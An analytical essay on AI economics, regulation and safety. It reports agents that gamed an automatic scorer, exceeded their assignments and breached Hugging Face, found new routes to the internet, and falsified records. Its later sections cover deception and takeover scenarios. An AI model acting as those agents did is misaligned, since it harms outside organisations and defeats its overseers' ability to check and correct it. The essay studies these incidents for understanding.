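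Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Many had unintentionally been given tasks with no solution, and they looked for a way to get a pass from the automatic scorer anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

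OpenAI set the scope of this investigation and could remove confidential material, although METR states that the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes them as often unreliable. The broad account still seems solid, since OpenAI had a strong incentive to play down what happened and didn't.

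The episode is awkward for Drexler's claim in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that bounded tasks don't lead systems to seek power or resources. Each agent had a bounded task, yet some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. Drexler could fairly reply that nothing effectively limited the agents' effort. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents behind the attack also used extremely large amounts of computing on reasoning. They were copies of a few models with the same incentive to cheat, whereas Drexler recommends varied and opposed systems. A bounded goal therefore isn't enough to prevent such behavior unless somebody also limits the system's effort and gives it an acceptable way to give up.

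After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding computers during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the packaging ChatGPT customers get, meaning its software and instructions. This is the best evidence that packaging matters. But OpenAI also found that agents probed beyond their limits more often as one training run went on, and that training had reinforced the habit. The packaging suppressed a tendency that was still in the model, which may be enough for one user but not for a whole service. If one risky task in a hundred went wrong without the packaging and one in ten thousand with it (both figures are invented), a company running a million such tasks a day would still have a hundred failures daily.

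Other laboratories have had similar trouble. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI in September withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

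An agent can do all this without malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It broke in because it was trying to pass a test.

### What carries over from electrical safety

Electricity can kill people and burn down houses, but it has no goals. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault kept alarms from reaching the control room, and within hours about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Engineers have made such hazards much rarer. American fire insurers began paying for laboratory tests of electrical equipment in 1894, and a national wiring code followed in 1897. Fuses and circuit breakers cut off a faulty circuit before anyone has diagnosed the fault, and grid operators can disconnect one region to protect the rest.

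Much of this has a counterpart in AI. Isolated computers correspond to separate circuits, and limits on an agent's permissions resemble limits on the current a socket can supply. Automatic shutdown corresponds to the fuse, which OpenAI lacked. OpenAI did not run its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning on these tests, and estimates that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and the company plans to make shutdown fully automatic. Investigating incidents also has a counterpart in AI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and let independent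 researchers examine the worst.

Some of the reasons these methods work for electricity don't hold for agents. Unlike a short circuit, an agent can look for a way around a safeguard. On 8 July, OpenAI finished rebuilding the system that agents had misused, and agents found another way to the internet the same day. Agents can also tamper with the evidence used to check them, and METR found that they had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. Models sometimes reason about how a test will score them, so passing a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave later than it is for a toaster. One agent's discovery can also spread to hundreds of others within hours, so failures are less independent than house fires.

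Insurers funded electrical testing because they had to cover the losses from fires. But a customer of an AI service who skips a check may save two dollars while the damage falls on a company that never bought the service, as happened to Hugging Face. Buyers will therefore tend to give agents more freedom than they would if they bore all the losses.

### Weak links and abrupt harm

Weak links delay the gains from AI, but Jones warns that they may hasten the harms, because breaking one link is enough to do damage. In the production function used earlier, with an elasticity of 0.3, an unlimited supply of a task with a 2% cost share raises output by 0.9%. Losing half of that task lowers output by about 3%, and losing nine-tenths of it cuts output roughly in half. A nine-tenths loss lasting one week would lower the year's output by about 1%, slightly more than a year of unlimited supply would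 add. The formula overstates these losses in some ways, because firms keep stocks and backups and can catch up on lost work, but it also leaves out losses that output doesn't measure, such as deaths.

An attacker can also choose which link to attack. If an economy depended on 100 services and each independently had a 1% chance of a crippling failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Large gains require machines to take over nearly all the essential tasks and firms to reorganise around them, but one successful attack is enough to cause harm, even before adoption. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face, for example, had no customers.

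Jones has deliberate misuse in mind, but an agent that exceeds its instructions could cause the same damage without anyone intending it.

AI can also strengthen the links. Cheeky Pint's October interview begins by discussing serious flaws that OpenAI's models had found in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Some had apparently gone unnoticed for about 20 years. Altman expects many more such discoveries, and hopes AI will help rebuild routers, operating systems and applications more securely. Defenders may well win in the end, but a model can find a flaw much faster than thousands of organisations can install the repair, because installation still depends on people, contracts and old equipment. The slow adoption that keeps economic growth near its usual rate also leaves old software in place for longer.

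A country could grow by 2% or 3% a year and still have a severe AI accident in the same decade, so steady growth would not be evidence that the danger was small. How long the harm lasts depends on what the AI is connected to. After the 2003 blackout, most people had power again within a few days, and a bank can often restore its records from copies. But a pathogen released from a virology laboratory would keep spreading after engineers had closed the breach.

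## Who supplies it, who is served and who regulates

No law requires AI companies to serve everyone or submit their prices for approval. Power and telephone companies accepted both duties largely because building a second network is so wasteful, so the case for treating AI companies the same way starts with what it costs them to supply AI.

### Why one set of wires

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one supplier can serve it more cheaply than several can. In a hypothetical town, suppose the wires cost $6 million a year and each kilowatt-hour costs another 4 cents to generate. If the town uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, a single company breaks even at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If two companies each wire every street and win half the customers, each must charge 16 cents to break even.

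They probably won't get it. Once the wires are up, each company gains from any sale above 4 cents, so they undercut each other until one fails or they merge. The survivor can then charge as much as customers will pay.

Samuel Insull did more than anyone to turn this reasoning into law. He had been Thomas Edison's private secretary, and in 1892 he took over Chicago Edison, one of many firms selling electricity in the city under overlapping franchises from the council. He bought up competitors and built larger power stations, which he then had to keep in use. A generator that runs two hours a day for evening lamps produces 730 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt of capacity. If that kilowatt costs $100 a year to own, it adds about 14 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. If streetcars and factories keep the generator running ten hours a day, it adds less than 3 cents. Each new kind of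 customer made the others cheaper to serve, which was a good argument for having one company serve them all.

In 1898 Insull, then president of the industry's trade association, proposed that states should give each electricity company a territory to itself and control its prices in return. Most of his colleagues disliked the idea. But cities had begun to build their own power stations, and the owners preferred a state commission to a municipal takeover. Wisconsin and New York put electricity under such commissions in 1907, and most states followed.

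A commission typically fixes the total that a company may collect from its customers in a year:

$$R = O + D + rB.$$

Here $O$ is running costs, $D$ is the year's wear on the equipment, $B$ is the value of the equipment and $r$ is the rate of return the commission allows. In the invented town, generation costs $4 million. If the wires cost $40 million and last twenty years, the wear is $2 million a year. An allowed return of 10% would add $4 million in the first year. The total is then $10 million, or 10 cents a unit.

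In exchange for that return, the company had to serve every customer in its territory at published rates, including remote houses as well as nearby factories. It had no such duty outside its territory, and in the mid-1930s about nine American farms in ten still had no mains electricity. The federal government eventually lent farmers' cooperatives the money to build lines. The commissions controlled the prices of Insull's operating companies but had little power over the holding companies above them, which collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors.

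Telephone companies reached a similar bargain for a slightly different reason. After Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies started up, and in many towns a shop had to pay for two telephones because customers of one network couldn't call the other. Besides duplicating wires, the split made telephone service less valuable to every customer. AT&T, Bell's successor, campaigned for a single universal system and ran one as a regulated monopoly for most of the twentieth century.

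### The same tests without the wires

Training a model is like building an electricity grid, in that most of the spending comes before the first customer arrives and each answer afterwards costs little. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. They noted that a single producer would be best on efficiency grounds alone, because rivals duplicate the cost of training large models for the same tasks. One model can also serve many industries with small adjustments, which spreads its cost further. Newcomers need chips, data and engineers that established companies have already secured. Vipra and Korinek expected a few suppliers of the most capable models and intense competition among suppliers of less capable ones.

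Fourteen months later the market looked very different, and Korinek and Vipra rewrote the paper. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) counted 16 laboratories with models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. Korinek and Vipra still argued that the market could become concentrated, but in the future. Spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled each year, so a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer suppliers. Growth in the market would offset this, and they did not claim to know whether spending or the market would grow faster.

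Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and running it costs $1 per million tokens. If customers buy a thousand trillion tokens, one supplier must charge $2 per million to break even, and two suppliers that split the market evenly must each charge $3. If customers buy a hundred times as many tokens and training costs no more, those prices fall to $1.01 and $1.02, so the duplicate training adds very little to the price. With electricity, a town with twice as many streets needs twice as much wire, so a second network wastes as much per household as before. A model doesn't have to be retrained when a new customer signs up, so duplicate training remains a serious waste only if training budgets grow as fast as the market.

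| | Local power lines | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Large cost before the first sale? | Yes | Yes |
| How long does the asset earn? | Decades | Often less than a year at the top |
| What does a second supplier duplicate? | Wires on every street | Training, however many customers there are |
| Can a rival copy the asset? | No | Partly, with published models and research |
| How does a customer change supplier? | Waits for another company to lay wires | Usually changes some software |

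Korinek and Vipra also think AI lacks most of the telephone's network effect, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. They worry more that AI could follow online platforms, where years of loss-making competition left one or two survivors that could raise prices. Habit might keep customers from switching to an equally good rival.

### How long a lead lasts

Once anyone can download an equally good model, a model's price should fall towards the cost of running it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the strongest open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when it would have been level with the leader. To allow for error in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It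 used a generous threshold, counting the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

When they required a higher score outright, the lag was six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI eight and a half months. So six months seems more accurate than four. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag may have grown a little.

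The true lag is probably longer still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that some of the difference may come from hosting companies that run the open models badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on Epoch's own test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

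A power line pays for itself over decades, but an AI model may have only months. If a model costs $1 billion to train and a free equivalent appears after four months, it must earn $250 million a month above its running costs to recover that cost in time, or $125 million a month if it has eight months. In practice, a closed model's commercial lead lasts longer than its lead on benchmarks, since most customers keep paying much higher prices for closed models. Open-weight competition also depends on companies being willing to give models away. Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service, although Meta had become known in AI for its downloadable Llama models. Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, that August, but it has no obligation to publish the next one.

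### The duty to carry

A common carrier must serve all customers on equal terms, whatever they use the service for. English courts imposed this duty on ferrymen and carriers of goods centuries ago, and legislators later extended versions of it to railways, telegraphs and telephones. A telephone company connects a call without asking what the callers plan to discuss. It may disconnect people who don't pay, and it may charge a factory differently from a flat, but it must treat similar customers alike.

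American internet providers have moved in and out of this category. According to The Nation's *Want Cheaper Flights?*, the Federal Communications Commission reclassified them in February 2015 as telecommunications services, like phone companies, so that it could stop them favouring some traffic. The commission dropped the rule in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025.

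AI suppliers choose whom they serve and what they will do for them. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model at the "Critical" level of danger for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company will widen access and loosen limits through a programme called Daybreak.

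Suppliers also refuse customers because of who owns them. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it intended to stop serving Cursor, a maker of programming tools, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off. SpaceX's AI business makes the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. A telephone company could not disconnect a customer for being bought by a competitor.

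AI companies nevertheless benefit from electric utilities' duty to serve. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (2026) argues that if AI transforms the economy as its builders predict, power regulators will have to accommodate the resulting demand for electricity, though not on the AI companies' preferred terms.

The safety argument for refusing is that a model can give users a plan for causing harm, whereas a telephone line only carries plans the callers already have. Power companies don't face this choice, because electricity doesn't provide instructions for making weapons. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning, from April 2025, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

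Refusing requests based on their content is imprecise, though. Suppose, again with invented rates, that one hacking-related request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter stops 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 malicious ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, many of them from people trying to secure their own systems. Checking who the customer is can work much better, which is the reason for giving Astra's full abilities to a selected group.

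Selection creates a different problem, because the supplier decides who can defend themselves. A large bank is more likely to be on the list than a rural hospital or the volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software. The supplier can also favour companies it has ties to. Vipra and Korinek note that OpenAI gave a few companies early access to GPT-4, and that Altman had been an early investor in one of them, Stripe. Restriction may only help temporarily, since open-weight models with similar skills could follow within a year. A few months could still be enough to repair the most important systems if the right people have the tool.

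Jacobin's demand shows a difficulty with the phrase "regulate AI like a utility". The article argues for stricter control because models are dangerous, but the oldest part of utility law would require suppliers to serve everyone. Pharmacy rules are one way to reconcile the two. A pharmacist must not sell morphine without a valid prescription, but in many places has little freedom to turn away a patient who has one. An AI supplier could likewise publish conditions for access to a dangerous ability and be required to serve every customer who met them. The hard part would be finding someone other than the supplier to write the conditions and hear appeals.

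### When the supplier is its own best customer

A power company rarely gains by keeping its electricity, because a kilowatt-hour is worth no more to the company than to a factory that buys it. One exception was the aluminium company Alcoa, which built dams to supply its own smelters, though smelting aluminium did not help it build better dams.

A developer of AI models has a stronger reason to keep its product for itself. It can use an hour on one of its chips to answer customers' questions or to do its own work, and the sensible choice is whichever earns more. Competition lowers what customers pay for that hour much more than it lowers what the developer could earn by using the hour itself. If a customer spends $100 on tokens and designs a material worth $1 million, the customer keeps almost all of the gain, whereas a developer that designed the material itself would keep all of it. Selling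 access also lets rivals train their own systems on the model's answers.

Private use can also lengthen the lead. The laboratory with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. If a laboratory's research runs 10% faster than its rivals', a four-month lead grows by 1.2 months over a year. If it runs 35% faster, the lead doubles. Anthropic's reported figure for the share of its research that Claude leads implies a speed-up of at most about 35%, but rivals have capable models too, and the lead grows only by the difference between the laboratories' speed-ups.

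Developers also have good reasons to sell. Revenue pays for chips, customers find faults, and a model held back for six months may be worth little if a competitor has released an equally good one. A company can also sell one model while using a better one itself.

The unreleased models of 2026 test which motive dominates. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous should also limit its own use of it, while a company that wants an advantage would keep using it. OpenAI did limit its own use, announcing before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that it would stop running its most capable models with tools, except for exempted work. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked that pause to an agent that had bypassed network controls. Shelving the model also cost the company sales.

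OpenAI's mathematics system fits the other motive better. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the company published 722 manuscripts written by a model that no customer could use. But it gave the results away, which a company intent on hoarding intelligence would be unlikely to do. The model may also have had few potential buyers at Altman's figure of $10 million for one proof. The strongest evidence for the worry is the hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to internal coding by AI. This shows that OpenAI finds its own models very useful, but not that it refuses to sell them.

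So the incentive exists, but behaviour in 2026 doesn't show that it has outweighed the reasons to sell. Outsiders also can't monitor this closely, because they can't tell whether a delay is for commercial or safety reasons.

Forecasts of concentrated power depend on the gap between the system a laboratory uses and the best system anyone else can buy or download. Epoch's estimate covers only models that outsiders could test, and its researchers warn that closed laboratories don't always release their best. If a laboratory uses a model for three months before releasing it, an open-weight lag of four to eight months means a real gap of seven to eleven. Korinek and Vipra expect that if AI came to do most cognitive work, control of it would bring political as well as economic power. A company heading for that kind of dominance might lose interest in selling its best system, even while cheap older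 models remained on sale, whereas an electricity monopolist uses its power to raise prices.

### Utility law for AI

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose applying the law of networks, platforms and utilities to AI. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Applications look competitive, but a few companies control the layers they depend on. The proposed tools include structural separation, which keeps a company in one layer from owning businesses in another, and rules requiring companies to serve all customers on equal terms. The professors also consider price regulation, rules requiring competing systems to work together, and public options, in which the government offers a service itself.

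They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate. Models improve every few months, but the layers and their owners have been fairly stable, and waiting gives the owners time to entrench themselves. They also prefer rules set in advance to antitrust cases brought after the damage, and doubt that open-source models can fully replace other competition.

Their case seems strongest for the lower layers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Regulators can control one layer and leave the others alone. When Britain privatised electricity from 1990, it separated the wires, which stayed under price control, from the power stations, which had to compete.

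Some recent measures adopt parts of this approach:

- In September 2025 a federal judge ordered Google, which had unlawfully monopolised internet search, to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.
- The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply the same month, makes cloud companies help customers move to a rival.
- California's SB 53, also from September 2025, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.
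- The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their best AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. The US Senate put it in a defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version in December 2025.

American antitrust law has sometimes required the owner of an essential facility, one that rivals can't readily reproduce, to serve users on fair terms. In an article on antitrust and utilities, Sitaraman argues that judges often impose utility duties in this way when legislators haven't. The Google order fits his argument. But none of the four measures sets a price for intelligence or obliges a model developer to serve anyone. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't do so either. It is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside audits.

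Price control is the part of utility law that suits AI models worst. Vipra and Korinek, who think the leading developers may one day need utility-style regulation, warn that regulators would struggle to learn a developer's true costs, which change quickly. An American commission commonly takes most of a year to decide a rate case, so by the time it had fixed a price, open-weight models might already match the product. Under the formula for $R$, a developer could also raise its profit by spending more. If a commission allows a 10% return and the company can raise money at 7%, every extra $1 billion of data centres adds $30 million a year to its profit. Competition already keeps prices low, so there may be little for a commission to correct.

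An exclusive territory would be worse, because it would have kept out the newcomers that made the market competitive. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman describes how DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, matched or beat American companies' models with a fraction of their resources. He and Narechania want rules that protect competition, so this objection applies more to Insull's bargain than to theirs.

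Established companies can also use regulation against their rivals. After overhead wires killed people in New York in the 1880s, Edison called for a ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold and he did not. Vipra and Korinek make a similar point about the heads of OpenAI and Google, who have asked for more AI regulation. Whatever the executives' motives, large companies can bear the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones.

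A rule of equal treatment avoids many of these problems, because a regulator can check whether a supplier treats similar customers alike without knowing what a token costs to produce. American suppliers might still challenge the rule in court by arguing that what a model will and won't write is protected speech. Even if the rule survived, it would apply only to services offered to the public, not to a model that its developer kept for itself. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders swift access to the leading companies' most capable tools, as long as this is safe. For a model like Astra, which its makers restricted because it was so good at breaking into computers, that condition could exclude the abilities that give the leading company its advantage.

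## How each assumption changes forecasts

A homeowner can predict how long a new kitchen will take from the builder's schedule or from how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The neighbours' kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help predict it. They usually give the better forecast, because builders tend to leave the same kinds of problems out of their schedules. Forecasters disagree about which past cases are similar to AI, and the cases they choose determine much of their forecast.

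### Which past to compare with

Jones compares AI with nine earlier inventions, including electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet, none of which moved American growth from its usual 2% a year. In a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, Jones adds that many of them also automated part of research, for example through better instruments, so AI's usefulness in the laboratory doesn't by itself set it apart from them.

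Farming and industry form a much smaller class with the opposite result. Robin Hanson, who expects today's AI to take decades to matter much, estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. By those estimates, farming made growth nearly 300 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. After another jump of similar size, world output would double every three weeks to three months.

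Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to forecast from a short record, shows how much the choice matters. It puts the chance of success in the next case at

$$\frac{\text{past successes}+1}{\text{past cases}+2}.$$

If success means a lasting rise in growth, none of Jones's nine inventions succeeded, so Laplace's rule of succession gives AI a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%. Farming and industry both succeeded, so using them as the comparison instead gives 75%.

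Neither number is very reliable. Historians remember farming and industry as revolutions partly because growth rose, so the cases in that class were selected by their outcome. Jones's class comes from one rich country after about 1870, roughly when extra output there stopped leading to more people. A fairer method would choose cases by a feature that someone could have checked in advance. Davidson suggests whether extra output increases the number of workers, as extra food did in farming societies and as output would again if it could be used to build machine workers. Whether AI belongs in the same class as farming then depends on how much human work it can do.

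Economists rely heavily on the first class. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) examines why people who expected great progress in AI still expected near-normal growth. The economists cited historical base rates, the usual pattern of general-purpose technologies, slow adoption, ageing populations, infrastructure shortages and government responses.

### Five forecasts and their assumptions

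Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is already history, because it relied on estimates of what GPT-4 could do. It remains the clearest example of a small forecast. Acemoglu applied Hulten's theorem to tasks and multiplied three numbers:

$$\underbrace{0.20}_{\text{work exposed to AI}}\times\underbrace{0.23}_{\text{part worth automating}}\times\underbrace{0.144}_{\text{cost saving}}\approx 0.0066.$$

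The result is a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. According to Karger and colleagues, he reasoned that most tasks exposed to AI were worth little, or AI could not yet do them reliably, or both.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year. They kept the method but interpreted the evidence on each number more generously, and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. They also compared AI with the spread of electricity in the 1920s and of digital technology around 2000. This reference-class argument favours a larger effect here. They expected the gain to fade unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

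Karger's team, which includes members of the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three levels of AI ability in 2030 and asked for growth forecasts under each. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for US growth in the late 2040s under it was 3.5% a year.

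The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts AI capabilities rather than GDP. The main milestone in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. On 10 November the group replaced that forecast with one subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to its list of posts.

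| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Jones and Tonetti, slower version | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2024 | 2024 | March 2026 | October 2025 to February 2026 | August and November 2026 |
| Stated condition | Ten years, AI of about GPT-4's ability | Ten years, the same AI | Automation continues as since 1950 | AI beats people at most tasks by 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
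| Share of tasks | About 5% | Larger | Rises slowly towards all | Most | All coding, then nearly all thinking |
| Elasticity of substitution | Hardly matters | Hardly matters | 0.3 | Each economist's own view | Not needed for the dates |
| Research loop | None | None in the main figure | Just below its threshold | Each economist's own view | Central |
| Adoption | Slow | Faster | At the historical pace | Each economist's own view | Needed only inside AI companies |
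| Acting beyond instructions | Left out | Left out | Left out | Not specified | Central to the group's risk estimate |
| Forecast | 0.07 points a year of extra productivity growth | 0.5 to 1.3 points | US growth of 2.5% in 2075 | US growth of 3.5% in 2045–49 | Intelligence explosion in 2027 |

The last two columns conflict less than they seem to, because an economist could accept the AI Futures Project's date for the arrival of very capable AI and still expect 3.5% growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mostly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it would arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025.

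Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The researchers also capped growth forecasts at 10% when pooling them, and some AI experts' forecasts were well above that, so the pooled estimates can't show how many people take explosive growth seriously. The AI experts' median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress was 5.3%, still far from explosive.

### Changing one assumption at a time

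The survey's numbers show why beliefs about economic effects matter so much. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 14% chance, and expects 3.5% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise, would forecast average growth of about 2.55%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises that forecast only to 2.7%. Keeping the chance at 14% but expecting 30% growth under rapid progress raises it to 6.3%.

The ceiling formula for a cheap input shows roughly what would justify expecting 30% rather than 3.5%. The starting case assumes that AI makes a third of all work free, that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and that the gains take 40 years to arrive, as they did with factory electricity. Output then ends up 1.5 times as high as it would have been, which adds about one percentage point a year to growth.

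| Change from the starting point | Output is multiplied by | Points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity falls to 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Research also makes the remaining work 2% a year more productive | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Elasticity rises to 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Gains arrive in 10 years | 1.5 | 4.1, for ten years |
| AI does 95% of the work | 20 | 7.8 |
| AI does 95% of the work and gains arrive in 10 years | 20 | 35, for ten years |

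The share of work AI does affects the forecast most, although the increase from a third to 95% is also the largest change in the table. No single change produces explosive growth, which requires AI that does nearly all work and reaches nearly everyone within about a decade. In that case, an elasticity of 0.3 would reduce the rise in growth from 35 percentage points to 14. The figures would be higher if the formula included workers moving into the remaining tasks and income from machines funding more machines.

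A research loop that only makes AI better at tasks it already does adds nothing here, because that work is already free. Research loops affect growth by letting AI do more tasks sooner, or by improving the scarce work that remains.

Acemoglu's forecast stays low when any one assumption changes. Automating all exposed tasks instead of 23% of them raises it from 0.07 to about 0.3 percentage points a year. Raising the labour cost saving on automated tasks from 27% to 100% has a slightly smaller effect. Aghion and Bunel's forecast is much higher because they changed several assumptions at once.

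Jones's forecast of slow growth could come from his assumptions about the elasticity or the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor attributes it almost entirely to the elasticity. The long-run growth formula from Aghion, Jones and Jones, the yearly rate of automation divided by one minus the elasticity, allows a rough check. At 2% automation and an elasticity of 0.2, growth is 2.5%. Raising the elasticity to 0.7, the top of the published range for capital and labour, gives 6.7%. Growth of 30% would require either an elasticity of 0.93 or, with the elasticity still at 0.2, machines taking over 24% of the remaining human tasks each year. Neither has been observed, but the second is much closer to what Bayesian Investor expects, so the real disagreement seems to be about the speed of automation.

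The AI Futures Project also offers a simple model that anyone can test. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. If uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time until the Automated Coder arrives is

$$t = D\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1},$$

where $D$ is the doubling time, $u$ is today's uplift and $U$ is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's best guesses in August were a doubling time of five months, an uplift of 2 and a milestone of 20. Those give 21 months, or about May 2028.

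| Changed input | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The assumption about today's uplift changes the forecast date most, and it is poorly measured. The 1.04 is the low end of the range from a METR study. METR thinks the study understated the effect because programmers who relied on AI were less willing to take part. The 4 comes from the survey of Anthropic's staff.

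The group also made forecasts from AI companies' revenue and from the length of task that AI can finish, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. It is weak confirmation, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit that their existing views may have influenced their choices. One of them also saw the simple model's results before settling on his numbers.

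Assuming that AI systems act beyond their instructions has little direct effect on any of these figures. It probably lowers growth forecasts indirectly, because companies must pay people to check agents they can't trust, and an accident can lead a supplier to withhold a model. The same assumption can greatly raise the forecast probability of catastrophe.

### Growth and catastrophe

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, has two endings. In both, an American company automates its own research and its systems soon surpass people. According to the Austrian magazine Industriemagazin's *AI 2027: Das düstere Szenario vom Kontrollverlust der KI-Labore*, the United States and China race in one ending until an AI deceives its operators and kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the American government forces the leading company to slow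 down and developers make the AI safer, but a small group of officials and executives ends up controlling it. Machines transform the economy at much the same rate early in both stories, so readers can't use a growth forecast to predict which ending to expect.

The group later put the chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from people's, causes human extinction at 10% to 30%, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026). If developers solve that problem, the group worries most that one person or a handful of people will control the world's only army of superintelligent machines. Qubit also describes a show of hands at one of Kokotajlo's talks, where about 40 of some 100 listeners worked at leading AI companies. They typically expected the first company to automate its research to be about three months ahead of its rivals, and to give up about one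 of those months for safety. The vote is weak evidence because the listeners chose to attend his talk, but it suggests that few of them expected a long pause for testing.

Takeover forecasts depend on a strong feedback loop in AI research, and on AI systems escaping human control or their owners using them to seize power. They require almost none of the changes that forecasts of explosive growth require, such as robots in hospitals or factories rebuilt around AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. National accounts would show almost nothing unusual before a takeover.

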